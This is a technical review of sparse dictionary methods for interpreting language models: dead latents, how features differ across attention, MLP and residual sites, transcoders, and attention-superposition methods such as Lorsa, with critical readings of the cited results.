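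Their experiments use only residual-stream activations, and the effect was small in GPT-2 and Pythia. They could train SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried. So there is good evidence that offsets kill latents, but no direct evidence that they do so at attention outputs.

### Do the explanations compete?

Simon and colleagues treat low rank as a separate cause of dead latents that can remain after centring removes the offset. In the genomic model Evo1, 4 of 4,096 directions contain 99% of the variance, and 73% of latents were dead at initialisation even after centring. Active subspace initialisation helped only when it used one or two directions, which is too few to make a large dictionary useful. Rescaling the activations to have equal variance in every direction left no dead latents.

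Simon and colleagues find that centring alone is usually enough unless the effective rank is below about 2% of the full dimension. This threshold can't be compared directly with the 60% figure, because they compute effective rank from variances, which are squared singular values, and so get lower numbers. In the four-dimensional example above, their formula gives 2.3 instead of 3.4. They also count dead latents mostly at initialisation, while Wang and colleagues count them after training.

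The attention experiments don't rule out an offset as a cause. The effective-rank calculation subtracts the mean, so it can't detect one. But the SAEs received uncentred activations and started with all biases at zero, as did those in Llama Scope. Neither design subtracts a shared bias before encoding, so a latent that starts below zero on every input has no obvious way to recover.

The success of active subspace initialisation fits both explanations. An entry that is large but nearly constant contributes little variance, so it lies mostly outside the active subspace, and projecting the latents onto that subspace would also remove most of their response to the offset. The control experiment with a random subspace doesn't separate the explanations either, because a random subspace would shrink the offset and the useful variation about equally.

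The AuxK result is evidence against a very large offset. Simon and colleagues explain that AuxK gives no gradient to latents that are always below zero. AuxK left only 55 dead latents at layer 15 attention, so if the version that Wang and colleagues used has the same limitation, hardly any latents there can have been always below zero. A moderate offset could still have kept latents out of the top 50. Low rank looks like the better explanation for attention outputs in language models, and offsets for the residual streams of many protein and vision models, but Wang and colleagues say that they haven't established causation.

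A small experiment could separate the two. One would train three SAEs on the same attention output with the same L0, dictionary size and optimiser:

- one with uncentred activations and random starting directions;
- one with centred activations and random starting directions;
- one with centred activations and latents that start in the active subspace.

The difference between the first two gives the effect of the offset, and the difference between the last two gives the effect of low rank. Counting dead latents before and after training would also show how many latents die during training.

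A check that needs even less computation is to measure $\gamma$ at every site in Llama Scope and see whether it predicts dead latents better than effective rank does. The values of $\gamma$ might also explain why the residual streams at layers 15 and 23 differ so much. Qwen3-4B allows a test in the other direction because its residual stream has a lower effective rank than its attention output. If low rank is the main cause, the residual dictionary should have more dead latents than the attention-output dictionary.

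## Do different sites yield different kinds of features?

Attention dictionaries lose more of their latents than dictionaries at other sites, and the latents that remain may represent different things. The transformer's architecture gives good reason to expect that, at the same layer, attention latents describe information from earlier tokens, MLP latents describe local patterns and what the model associates with them, and residual latents cover everything that has built up about the token and its context. The evidence supports the prediction about attention fairly well and the one about MLPs only weakly. Interpretability scores differ little between sites.

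### Predictions from the architecture

One of the attention latents that Kissane and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small activates in phrases like "suspects, aged 16 to" and promotes "17". An MLP processes each position separately, so the MLP at "to" can use the number only if an attention layer has already moved it there. The residual stream after the layer should contain the token "to", the number, and anything else earlier layers have computed about the passage.

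In the attention latents that Kissane and colleagues studied closely, direct feature attribution showed that earlier tokens supplied most of the activation. This pattern does not always hold, since a head can also attend to its own position. Many latents of the early heads in GPT-2 Small respond to a single token or a pair of adjacent tokens.

The idea that MLPs recall associations comes from viewing them as key-value memories, in which each hidden neuron detects a pattern in its input (the key) and adds a fixed vector to the output (the value). Evidence that MLP latents are mostly local is indirect. The reconstruction error of MLP dictionaries peaks at around the tenth token, and Lieberum and colleagues speculate that local processing causes this. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025), an annotator sorted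 50 latents from an MLP-output SAE at layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B. Six tracked surface patterns (such as a particular word or punctuation mark), nine tracked broader concepts (such as a topic or sentiment), and 35 had no clear pattern. So MLP latents are not limited to short word sequences, perhaps because attention has already brought context into the MLP's input.

That the residual stream accumulates information follows from the equation for the sum, but the equation doesn't say which parts a dictionary will pick out. *ADAPT* (2026), which searches for prompts that activate a given latent, sorted residual latents from six layers of Gemma 2 2B by three properties:

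- how narrow a stretch of text the latent is active on;
- how many different tokens activate it most strongly;
- how often it activates overall.

Some latents responded to one specific token, others to many tokens with a shared role, and some stayed active over long stretches of text. Residual latents can be easier to describe by what they do than by what triggers them. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes one in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple description.

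None of these studies compares the content of latents at all three sites under the same scheme. A direct test would compare dictionaries of equal size and sparsity at one layer on the three *ADAPT* properties and on the share of each latent's activation that depends on earlier tokens.

### Are induction latents unique to attention?

Kissane and colleagues conjectured in 2024 that induction latents occur only at attention sites, since they knew of none in earlier MLP dictionaries. This is weak evidence, because the main MLP dictionary they cite, by Bricken and colleagues, comes from a transformer with a single block. The usual induction mechanism needs two attention layers, one to record which token came before and another to use that record, so a one-block model would have few induction features at any site.

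The conjecture is probably right that induction starts in attention, since an MLP can't compare two positions. The attention layer then adds its result to the residual stream. The "board" latent in GELU-2L is in the model's last layer, and removing it raised the loss mostly where "board" was the right next token. The output layer reads only the final residual vector, so the latent's signal must have reached that vector. An MLP after the attention sublayer can also respond to the signal, so the architecture allows induction latents in an MLP dictionary.

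It is less certain that a residual dictionary would give induction its own latent, partly because the feature may be too small relative to the residual stream. Suppose an induction feature adds a vector of length 1, while a typical attention output has length 2 and a typical residual vector has length 10. If researchers rescale the activations at each site to a typical length of 1, the feature has length 0.5 in the attention output but only 0.1 in the residual stream. An L1 penalty of $\lambda = 0.4$ lowers the best activation by 0.2, so the feature's activation is 0.3 in the attention dictionary and zero in the residual dictionary. A residual dictionary with $\lambda$ below 0.2 could still represent the feature.

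The other obstacle is that the residual stream mixes different reasons for the same prediction. After "chalk", a model may predict "board" from knowledge of the word alone, and the attention latent stayed inactive in that case. A residual dictionary might learn one latent for "the next token is 'board'" that activates whether the prediction comes from induction or from knowledge of the word. The dictionary would then contain the induction signal but have no latent specific to induction.

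The conjecture is likely false as a claim about where the information can be found, but it could still describe many real dictionaries. This conclusion rests on the architecture and the ablation, without a search of a residual dictionary. Such a search would be easy, because the check Kissane and colleagues ran on their candidate induction latents needs only activations. One could run it on residual latents, then test those that pass on cases like "chalk".

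### Ratings of interpretability

The human study by Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Gemma 2 9B covered all three sites, but they report its results by training method and not by site. They used 81 SAEs, one for each combination of three sites, three layers (9, 20 and 31), three training methods and three sparsity levels (L0 near 20, 75 and 150). Five raters each judged one latent from every SAE, answering "yes", "maybe" or "no" when asked if it was mostly monosemantic. This gave 405 ratings, or 135 per site. Even if the results were broken down by site, a sample of that size would reliably show only large differences. If about half of the latents were judged monosemantic, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two sites would be roughly 12 percentage points.

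Their automated study is much larger and does break results down by site. Gemini Flash, a Google language model, wrote an explanation for each latent from texts that activate it, then used the explanation to predict the latent's activation on every token of the same texts. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. They scored 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs, so sampling error in the site averages should be tiny. Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that $z$ and layer 20 "seem to perform worst".

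Something other than the site may still explain the difference. Latents within each group varied widely, and the groups combine SAEs with very different sparsity. The scoring method might also favour some sites. An induction latent can activate on almost any word, so a good explanation has to refer to earlier text, which is harder to write and apply than "activates on the word 'bank'". Attention latents could therefore score low because they are harder to describe, even if each has one clear role.

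Paulo and colleagues compared residual and MLP latents in Llama 3.1 8B. Their pipeline shows a larger Llama model 40 short texts on which a latent activates and asks for an explanation. Another prompt then tests the explanation in two ways. In **detection**, the scorer must say which texts activate the latent. In **fuzzing**, it sees texts with some tokens marked and must say whether the marks are correct. Each latent gets 100 activating texts, spread evenly from its weakest to its strongest activations, and 100 others. These are the median scores, with the range of the middle half of latents in brackets:

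| What the explanation describes | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Random explanation | 0.51 (0.45–0.57) | 0.51 (0.45–0.58) |
| Latents of an SAE with random weights | 0.55 (0.50–0.60) | 0.54 (0.50–0.59) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MLP SAE | 0.79 (0.69–0.86) | 0.79 (0.64–0.85) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, residual SAE | 0.81 (0.71–0.86) | 0.83 (0.68–0.85) |

The residual dictionary scores 0.02 and 0.04 higher. Paulo and colleagues describe a test set of about 500 latents. If each row uses about that many, the standard error of these gaps is around 0.01, so they are probably more than sampling noise. They are still small compared with the spread among latents. If the scores were roughly normal, a random residual latent would outscore a random MLP latent only 55 to 58% of the time.

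Other choices have effects just as large. In Gemma 2 9B, increasing the number of residual latents from 16,000 to 131,000 raised the median scores by 0.03 and 0.04. Paulo and colleagues don't list the L0 of the two Llama dictionaries, so a difference in sparsity could explain some or all of the gap. They also say that residual SAEs did better in Gemma 2 9B, but give no scores for its MLP SAEs.

The texts in this test are only 32 tokens long, and Paulo and colleagues expect it to work poorly for latents that depend on longer contexts. This would be a serious problem for attention latents, which they didn't test. Their scores also measure only how well one can predict when a latent activates. Latents that scored low on fuzzing tended slightly to have more easily explained effects on the output.

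Comparing percentages across papers is even riskier. Kissane and colleagues judged 80% of live attention latents in GPT-2 Small interpretable, while Ye and colleagues' annotator found a pattern in 30% of MLP latents in Gemma 2 2B. The two studies differ in model, dictionary, rater and criteria, so the 50-point gap is almost no evidence of a difference between attention and MLPs.

### A test with ambiguous words

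*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) used words with more than one meaning to test dictionaries at all three sites in layer 4 of GPT-2 Small. For example, "space" can mean the region beyond the atmosphere or a gap between teeth. The dataset has 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in both sentences in half of the pairs and different meanings in the rest.

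For each pair, they find the most active latent at the shared word in each sentence and check whether it is the same latent. Ideally it would be the same when the meaning is the same and different when the meaning differs. They report several scores:

- **Recall** is the share of same-meaning pairs that have the same top latent.
- **Specificity** is the share of different-meaning pairs that have different top latents.
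- **Precision** is the share of pairs with the same top latent in which the meaning really is the same.
- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

Minegishi and colleagues found that the residual and MLP dictionaries had higher F1 scores than the attention dictionary, which had markedly higher specificity. They plot these results without listing the values. They conclude that attention helps distinguish a word's different meanings.

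This conclusion is plausible, but the scores don't establish it, because a dictionary can do well on either one without representing meaning at all. Minegishi and colleagues point out that a dictionary with random top latents has a specificity near 1. The reverse also holds for F1. A dictionary that always uses the same latent for the same word, whatever it means, gets an F1 of 0.67. The table compares these two extremes with two public SAEs that they tested:

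| Dictionary | Recall | Specificity | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random top latent | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Same top latent whenever the word is the same | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Public SAE, GPT-2 Small, layer 4 | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Public residual SAE, Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 0.74 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

The public GPT-2 SAE has a good F1, but it uses the same top latent for 62% of the pairs with different meanings, so much of its score comes from detecting the word rather than its meaning. The Gemma SAE has a lower F1 than a dictionary that always uses the same top latent for both uses of a word. Accuracy is a better measure here, because that dictionary and one that never uses the same top latent both score 0.5.

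The site results can be explained more simply, without assuming that attention latents represent word meanings. On this reading, residual and MLP latents in layer 4 tend to depend on the word itself, while attention latents change with the surrounding text, whether or not the word's meaning changes. This fits the expectation that attention outputs contain information from other tokens.

The set-up also limits what the test can show about sites. The default dictionaries were not very sparse. Minegishi and colleagues list an L0 of 531 for a vector with 768 entries, while most of the GPT-2 Small attention dictionaries that Kissane and colleagues trained have an L0 of about 20. With hundreds of active latents, the top one may represent only a small part of the activation. Minegishi and colleagues also used the same sparsity coefficient at every site, which can produce very different L0s when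 activation sizes differ. They trained the dictionaries on text from the same dataset as the test, so the results may not carry over to dictionaries trained on ordinary text.

Some latents seem to capture meaning. When "space" appears in a sentence about astronauts, the top latent promotes words such as "flight" and "gravity", but when "space" means the gap between teeth, the top latent promotes "Layout" and "vacated".

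### Raw MLP units as a baseline

Ye and colleagues asked whether an MLP needs a dictionary in the first place. An MLP already writes its output as a weighted sum of fixed directions:

$$m = \sum_i h_i(x)\, v_i + b$$

Here $h_i(x)$ is the activation of hidden neuron $i$ and $v_i$ is the direction it adds. The equation has the same form as an SAE's decoder, so one can treat each neuron as a latent. The reconstruction is then exact and requires no training. Ye and colleagues also tried keeping only the ten most active neurons for each token to make the activations sparse.

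They scored both versions, and public SAEs for the MLP output, on SAEBench, a standard set of tests. The explanation score measures how well a language model can predict activations from a written description. Sparse probing measures how accurately a simple classifier can read a property such as sentiment from the latents. Spurious-cue removal tests whether one can separate two properties that tend to occur together, such as gender and profession. These are results for a middle layer of each model, with a model with random weights as a control:

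| Model and measure | MLP-output SAE | All raw units | Ten most active raw units | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, explanation score | 0.782 | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| Gemma 2 2B, sparse probing | 0.846 | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.798 |
| Gemma 2 2B, spurious-cue removal | 0.170 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.004 |
| Gemma 2 2B, variance explained | 70% | 100% | 16% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, explanation score | 0.817 | 0.751 | 0.807 | 0.656 |
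| Llama 3.1 8B, sparse probing | 0.879 | 0.876 | 0.832 | 0.837 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, spurious-cue removal | 0.219 | 0.048 | 0.030 | 0.053 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, variance explained | 59% | 100% | 24% | 100% |

Ye and colleagues conclude that raw units are nearly as interpretable as SAE latents. The explanation scores support this for the ten most active units, but less so for the full set. In Gemma, random weights score 0.679 and the SAE scores 0.103 higher. The full set of raw units achieves 30% of that gain, and the ten most active units achieve 90%. In Llama, the figures are 59% and 94%. The error bars on these scores are about ±0.25, far wider than any of the gaps between them, though the order is the same in both models.

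The ten most active units are a poor substitute in other ways, since they explain only 16% and 24% of the variance in the MLP output and score slightly below random weights on probing. Using all the units solves both problems but gives up sparsity and some interpretability. The SAE is the only option in the table that has both a high explanation score and a fairly good reconstruction.

The human check found even less difference. The annotator, one of the paper's authors, didn't know which were latents and which were neurons, and judged 15 of 50 SAE latents and 14 of 50 neurons interpretable. With samples this small, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 18 percentage points, so the check could have missed a moderate advantage for either.

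Paulo and colleagues got a very different result for neurons. When they kept the 32 most active neurons per token in Llama 3.1 8B, the median scores were 0.55 for fuzzing and 0.53 for detection, about the same as for an SAE with random weights. The difference may be partly due to keeping 32 neurons instead of ten. It may also be because their test includes weak activations as often as strong ones, and a neuron with several roles is probably hardest to explain when it is weakly active. So it is too early to say that raw units in general are nearly as interpretable as SAE latents.

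SAEs tend to split a simple concept, such as "this word starts with S", over several latents. The raw units do better on this measure of redundancy, scoring 0.000 against 0.087 for the Gemma SAE, where lower is better. The SAEs' largest advantage is on spurious-cue removal, where they score about four times as high, but Ye and colleagues warn that this measure is very unstable. Neither method could change a single fact about an entity, such as a country's capital, in more than about 1% of cases.

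An MLP dictionary has to improve on the MLP's own neurons, which need no extra training and have no reconstruction error. It probably does when one needs a short list of latents that still accounts for most of the output. If the aim is only to find some interpretable units, the neurons are a reasonable place to start. The residual stream and attention layers have no equally good baseline. The entries of a residual vector have no special meaning on their own, and the natural units of an attention layer are its heads, most of which seem to have several roles.

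## When is it better to model a sublayer's computation than its output?

Dictionaries trained on MLP outputs and attention outputs describe the vector that a sublayer wrote, but not how the sublayer produced it from its input. This is enough to study what information a layer adds, but not for circuit analysis, which traces a behaviour back through the latents that caused it and has to cross a sublayer at every step. Researchers have therefore trained sparse models of the sublayers themselves. The evidence on whether these models are more faithful than SAEs is mixed for MLPs, and there is much less evidence of any kind for attention.

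### Links through an MLP

Suppose an SAE trained before an MLP has a latent for Polish surnames, and removing that latent on one sentence switches off some latent in the MLP's output. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) gives this example and points out that the experiment does not rule out that an English surname would also switch on the output latent, or that the output latent stays off in other sentences with a Polish surname.

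The difficulty comes from the MLP's nonlinear function $g$. Write $u_n$ for the input weights of hidden neuron $n$ and $v_n$ for the direction it writes. Take a latent $i$ before the MLP with direction $d_i$, and a latent $j$ after it with encoder weights $w_j$. Leaving out biases and normalisation, a small increase in latent $i$ changes latent $j$ at the rate

$$\sum_n (w_j^\top v_n)\; g'(u_n^\top x)\; (u_n^\top d_i)$$

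The first and last factors are constants, but the middle one depends on everything else in the input $x$, so a link between two latents can be strong on one token and absent on the next. GPT-2 Small has 3,072 of these terms in each layer.

A **transcoder** replaces the MLP with a wider and sparser one. It has the same form as an SAE, except that it takes the MLP's input $x$ and predicts the MLP's output $m$:

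$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{m} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert m - \hat{m} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)$$

Now take latent $i$ in one layer's transcoder and latent $j$ in a later layer's. Latent $i$ adds $f_i d_i$ to the residual stream, and latent $j$ reads the stream with its encoder weights $w_j$. The direct contribution of $i$ to $j$ is therefore

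$$f_i\,(w_j^\top d_i)$$

The dot product depends only on the weights. If it is 0.5, an activation of 3 adds 1.5 to latent $j$ on every input. A similar formula covers information that moves between tokens. If head $h$ gives weight $A^h_{ts}$ to token $s$ when processing token $t$, then latent $i$ at $s$ contributes

$$A^h_{ts}\, f_i(s)\,\left(w_j^\top W_O^h W_V^h d_i\right)$$

to latent $j$ at $t$, where $W_V^h$ is the head's value matrix. Once the attention weights and the normalisation scales are fixed, every direct link is linear.

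The links are linear only up to the next activation function. Latent $j$ can stay off despite a strong positive link, because other latents may lower its pre-activation. The constants are also exact only for the transcoder, and they describe the original MLP only as well as the transcoder approximates it.

Dunefsky and colleagues tested how much they could learn from these constants by trying to work out what latents in GPT-2 Small respond to without reading any text that activates them. For one latent in layer 8, the strongest contributions came from semicolon latents at the current token, and from latents for a year, a surname and an opening bracket at earlier tokens. They guessed that the layer 8 latent activates on semicolons in citations with several references. The examples that activated it most strongly, such as "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", confirmed this.

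They also studied prompts like "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where the model should continue with a number above 37. They kept only the most variable latents of the layer-10 transcoder and compared this with keeping the same number of MLP neurons. With fewer than 24 units, the latents did better than the neurons, and a handful recovered most of the model's performance. Adding the 24th latent caused performance to drop sharply. Even the full transcoder did not match the original MLP, so its description of the computation was shorter but incomplete.

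### Do transcoders preserve the model's predictions?

A transcoder has a harder task than an SAE because it must predict a vector from a different one, while the SAE receives the vector it must reproduce. Dunefsky and colleagues still found that transcoders performed as well as or better than MLP-output SAEs at the same L0 on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B. However, they tuned the learning rate on transcoders and used the same rate for the SAEs, which may have worsened the SAEs' results.

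Lieberum and colleagues found the opposite when they trained a set of transcoders for Gemma 2 2B. At equal L0, the transcoders raised the model's loss more than the MLP-output SAEs did, in layers throughout the model. They list several possible reasons:

- Transcoders may scale less well to larger models or to newer architectures. Gemma 2 has gated MLPs, in which each hidden neuron multiplies two readings of the input.
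- JumpReLU may help SAEs more than transcoders.
- Other improvements in training may also favour SAEs. Dunefsky and colleagues used no method to prevent dead latents.
- One of the two implementations may contain an error.

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, offer another explanation. If only 32 latents are active, a small change in the input can move the transcoder's output along at most 32 directions. A real MLP typically responds along many more. They therefore add a linear path from input to output, which gives a **skip transcoder**:

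$$\hat{m} = W_{\text{dec}}\,\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Their results compare both kinds of transcoder with MLP-output SAEs of the same size. The explanation score is fuzzing accuracy:

| Model | Active latents | Score: SAE | Score: transcoder | Score: skip | Loss increase: SAE | Loss increase: transcoder | Loss increase: skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
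| Pythia-160M | 32 | 74.6% | 85.4% | 86.4% | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-160M | 64 | 71.8% | 83.7% | 86.9% | 0.79% | 1.46% | 0.59% |
| Pythia-410M | 32 | 78.4% | – | 89.5% | 0.49% | – | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 77.2% | – | 85.7% | 1.50% | – | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 80.5% | – | 84.6% | 1.60% | – | 0.53% |

The plain transcoders raised the loss more than the SAEs in both Pythia-160M settings, which agrees with the Gemma Scope result. Strangely, the plain transcoder got worse when the number of active latents doubled, so something may have gone wrong in training. The skip transcoders did better than the SAEs in every row, including on Gemma 2 2B, where Lieberum and colleagues found that transcoders did worse than SAEs. The table has no plain transcoder for Gemma, so it's unclear how much of the improvement over SAEs on that model comes from the skip path.

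The skip path moves part of the MLP's computation out of the latents and into $W_{\text{skip}}$, a dense matrix that nobody has yet interpreted. Links through it are still constant, but because the matrix is dense, nearly every earlier latent has some link to every later one. Paulo and colleagues leave interpreting it for future work.

### Why transcoder latents score as more interpretable

The gap in explanation scores is 11 to 15 points on Pythia-160M but only 4 on Gemma 2 2B. With about 500 latents per dictionary, sampling noise can't explain it. But an explanation score depends only on when a latent activates, which the encoder determines. A transcoder's encoder takes the MLP's input, while an MLP-output SAE's encoder takes the MLP's output. Transcoder latents could therefore score higher because latents computed from the MLP's input are easier to explain, rather than because the transcoder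 models the MLP's computation.

Dunefsky and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing a transcoder with an SAE trained on the MLP's *input*, at layer 15 of Pythia-410M. They blindly rated 50 latents from each and judged 41 transcoder latents and 38 SAE latents interpretable. The margin of error on that difference is about 16 percentage points, so either method could still have a moderate advantage. Running the automated test of Paulo and colleagues on MLP-input SAEs would settle the question with little effort.

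### A model with known units

None of these scores can show whether a dictionary has found the units that the MLP uses. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a five-layer model in which those units are known and trained it on short children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons but keeps only the eight most active for each token. According to automated scoring, these neurons were much easier to explain than those of an ordinary model with the same loss.

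In one experiment, an SAE and a transcoder were trained on the MLP in layer 2, both with 8,192 latents and eight active. Each true neuron was then matched to the learned direction closest to the one it writes. The average cosine similarity was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the SAE, and the transcoder's reconstruction error was 3.8 times lower. With 8,192 random directions in a 256-dimensional space, the closest match would have a cosine of about 0.24 by chance, so the transcoder's relative lead is larger after accounting for chance.

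One objection is that this transcoder has exactly the same form as the MLP it imitates. Korznikov and colleagues repeated the experiment with different numbers of active latents and other sparsity methods, and the transcoder did better every time. They also point out that the MLP's output is a sparse sum of fixed directions, as an SAE assumes. These are good replies, but the target in every test was still a sparse MLP. The result shows that transcoders are better than SAEs at finding sparse units where such units exist, and an ordinary MLP may not have them.

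### Neurons in disguise

The MLP's own neurons may be the units that transcoders find most reliably in ordinary models. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) searched 13 public transcoders of Gemma, Qwen and Llama models for latents whose encoder and decoder both closely match a single neuron, usually with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. These latents are a minority of the dictionary and are rare in most early layers, but in late layers they account for over half of all latent activations.

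Further experiments, mostly on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, suggest that the other latents are less trustworthy:

- **Different random seeds.** Of the latents that recurred when Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained a transcoder with 32,000 latents, 78% matched a neuron. In a transcoder with a million latents the share was 48%, but only about 22,000 latents recurred at all.
- **Movement during training.** In TopK transcoders, many latents that don't match a neuron stay close to their random starting directions.
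- **Response to small changes.** The Jacobian is the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each input. The transcoder's Jacobian had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with that of the MLP. The neuron-like latents alone did equally well, and the rest alone reached about 0.05.

The Jacobian result matters most for circuit analysis, because the links between latents are supposed to describe how outputs respond to inputs. A transcoder can predict the MLP's output well on ordinary text and still get these responses wrong. Sparsity itself probably explains part of why the similarity is only 0.3. When Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the most active neurons in late layers, the similarity was about as high as the transcoder's or somewhat higher.

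Transcoders find some things that neurons miss. In a test on 1,500 two-word phrases, the best transcoder latent activated most strongly on the right phrase 76% of the time, while the best neuron almost never did. Some latents also combine a few neurons into a cleaner unit, such as one for the colour red. It is uncertain whether the model itself uses these units. The main experiments cover only dense base models and single-layer transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that MLP-output SAEs might be a better basis for tracing circuits, but don't test this.

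For MLPs, the case for a transcoder is therefore strongest when the aim is to trace which latents cause which. Each important link is worth checking by intervening on the original model. In late layers, it is also worth checking whether a neuron would do the same job as the latent. An output SAE is a reasonable choice if one only wants to know what the MLP added to the residual stream. *Circuit Tracing* (2025) extends the transcoder approach with a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents help predict the outputs of several MLPs.

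### Attention superposition

Attention has a similar problem, because its natural unit, the head, may not match the layer's individual behaviours. **Attention superposition** is the hypothesis that a layer performs more separate attention behaviours than it has heads. One behaviour would then be spread over several heads, and one head would take part in several behaviours.

Suppose one head copies a name and also adds a signal about punctuation, while a second head copies the same name and subtracts the punctuation signal. Together they copy only the name. Someone studying either head alone would see attention to both names and punctuation and describe a function that the layer as a whole doesn't perform.

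Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, report that this possibility became a research priority at Anthropic, partly because of a toy model that showed it by packing five attention behaviours into two heads. The evidence from real models is less direct. Many heads seem to have several roles, and many attention-output latents draw on several heads. An output dictionary can capture a behaviour spread across heads in one latent, but each contributing head's attention pattern still needs to be explained.

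### Low-rank sparse attention

He and colleagues designed low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa, to give each behaviour a single pattern. This is the replacement layer of small heads mentioned earlier, here called units, and training minimises the error in predicting the original layer's output. For the token at position $i$, each unit works as follows:

1. **It attends.** The unit computes queries and keys from the residual stream, as an ordinary head does, and turns them into attention weights $A_{ij}$.
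2. **It reads.** At each earlier position $j$, and at $i$ itself, it takes the dot product of the residual vector with one fixed direction. This gives a single number, $w_v^\top x_j$, where an ordinary head would produce a whole vector.
3. **It sums.** Its activation is the weighted total $f_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,(w_v^\top x_j)$.
4. **It writes.** If its activation is among the $K$ largest in the layer, it adds $f_i w_o$ to the output, where $w_o$ is another fixed direction.

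In Pythia-160M, each layer gets about 6,000 units in place of 12 heads, with 64 active per token. In Llama-3.1-8B, it gets about 32,000 units in place of 32 heads, with 128 active. Both versions have eight times as many parameters as the original attention layers.

The units are not fully independent, because groups of 64 in Pythia and 128 in Llama share one set of query and key matrices. Ideally each unit would have its own simple rule for where to attend, but performance dropped sharply when He and colleagues made the queries and keys smaller than those of the original heads. Giving every unit its own full-size matrices would take too many resources. Training the shared matrices from random values left 11.3% of the variance unexplained, compared with 12.4% when they were frozen at the original heads' values, so the trained matrices are not just copies of the originals.

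One unit in Pythia-160M handles induction for the word "you". It reads from latents for "you" and "your", attends to a "you" that followed an earlier copy of the current word, and writes a direction that promotes "you". Two of the original heads, 5.0 and 5.7, contribute almost equally to this unit. In Llama, six units carry the numbers in "36 + 62 =" to the final token. One responds when the first number is between 27 and 43, another when its last digit is 4 to 6, and a third when its last digit is 6 to 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. The other three units identify 62 in the same way.

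He et al. give inconsistent figures for how common superposition is. In their main text, they put the share of units that span several heads at about 25%, but their detailed counts for Pythia-160M, given earlier, imply about half. The 25% could refer to units that need exactly two heads or to those that need three or more, since each group makes up about a quarter. Both figures depend on the 90% cut-off used in those counts and on Lorsa having found the right units.

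Lorsa units are about as interpretable as the latents of attention-output SAEs. In 24 comparisons across the layers of Pythia-160M, the units scored significantly higher in six, lower in three, and tied in the rest. Their reconstruction error is higher than that of SAEs with as many parameters, as expected, because the SAE receives its target as input. Most units are inactive, so Lorsa wastes capacity, as attention-output dictionaries do. It also models each layer separately and would miss a behaviour spread over several layers.

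### Why a head attends where it does

An attention-output dictionary can show which tokens a latent's information came from, but not why the head attended to them. Lorsa only partly solves this, because a unit's attention weights still come from a product of queries and keys with many dimensions. One can break that product down using a residual-stream dictionary. The score that head $h$ gives to token $j$ when processing token $i$ is, apart from scaling and biases,

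$$(W_Q^h x_i)^\top (W_K^h x_j)$$

where $W_Q^h$ and $W_K^h$ are the head's query and key matrices. Replacing both residual vectors with their active latents gives

$$\sum_{p,q} f_p(x_i)\, f_q(x_j)\,\left(d_p^\top W_Q^{h\top} W_K^h\, d_q\right) + \text{terms with reconstruction errors}$$

Each term belongs to a pair of latents, one at each token, and the bracketed coefficient is constant. For an induction head, one latent might mean "this word is 'Harry'" and the other "the previous word is 'Harry'". If their activations are 2 and 3 and the coefficient is 0.5, the pair adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score.

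In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) use feature interactions of this kind to explain attention patterns. They add the results to attribution graphs, which map how latents influence one another on a given prompt. The rules of Friedman and colleagues also link each pair to the output latent it raises or lowers.

With 60 active latents at each token, the sum has 3,600 pairs of latents for each head and each pair of tokens. Kissane and colleagues needed only eight pairs to explain most of the variation in one head's attention on the indirect-object task, but that was a narrow set of prompts. A token's attention weight also depends on the other tokens' scores, so a full explanation has to cover those too. Adding 3 to one token's score makes its weight about 20 times as large relative to the others, but adding 3 to every score leaves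 all the weights unchanged.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) looks for structure directly in the queries and keys. The method splits their shared space into a few low-dimensional parts. A token gets a high attention score when its key aligns with the query in one of these parts. In language models, some of the parts correspond to categories of meaning.

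### A mixed set for GPT-2 Small

These tools can be combined. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, trained 48 dictionaries for GPT-2 Small:

- 12 SAEs on the attention outputs (after $W_O$), one per layer;
- 24 SAEs on the residual stream, before each attention and MLP sublayer;
- 12 transcoders, one per MLP.

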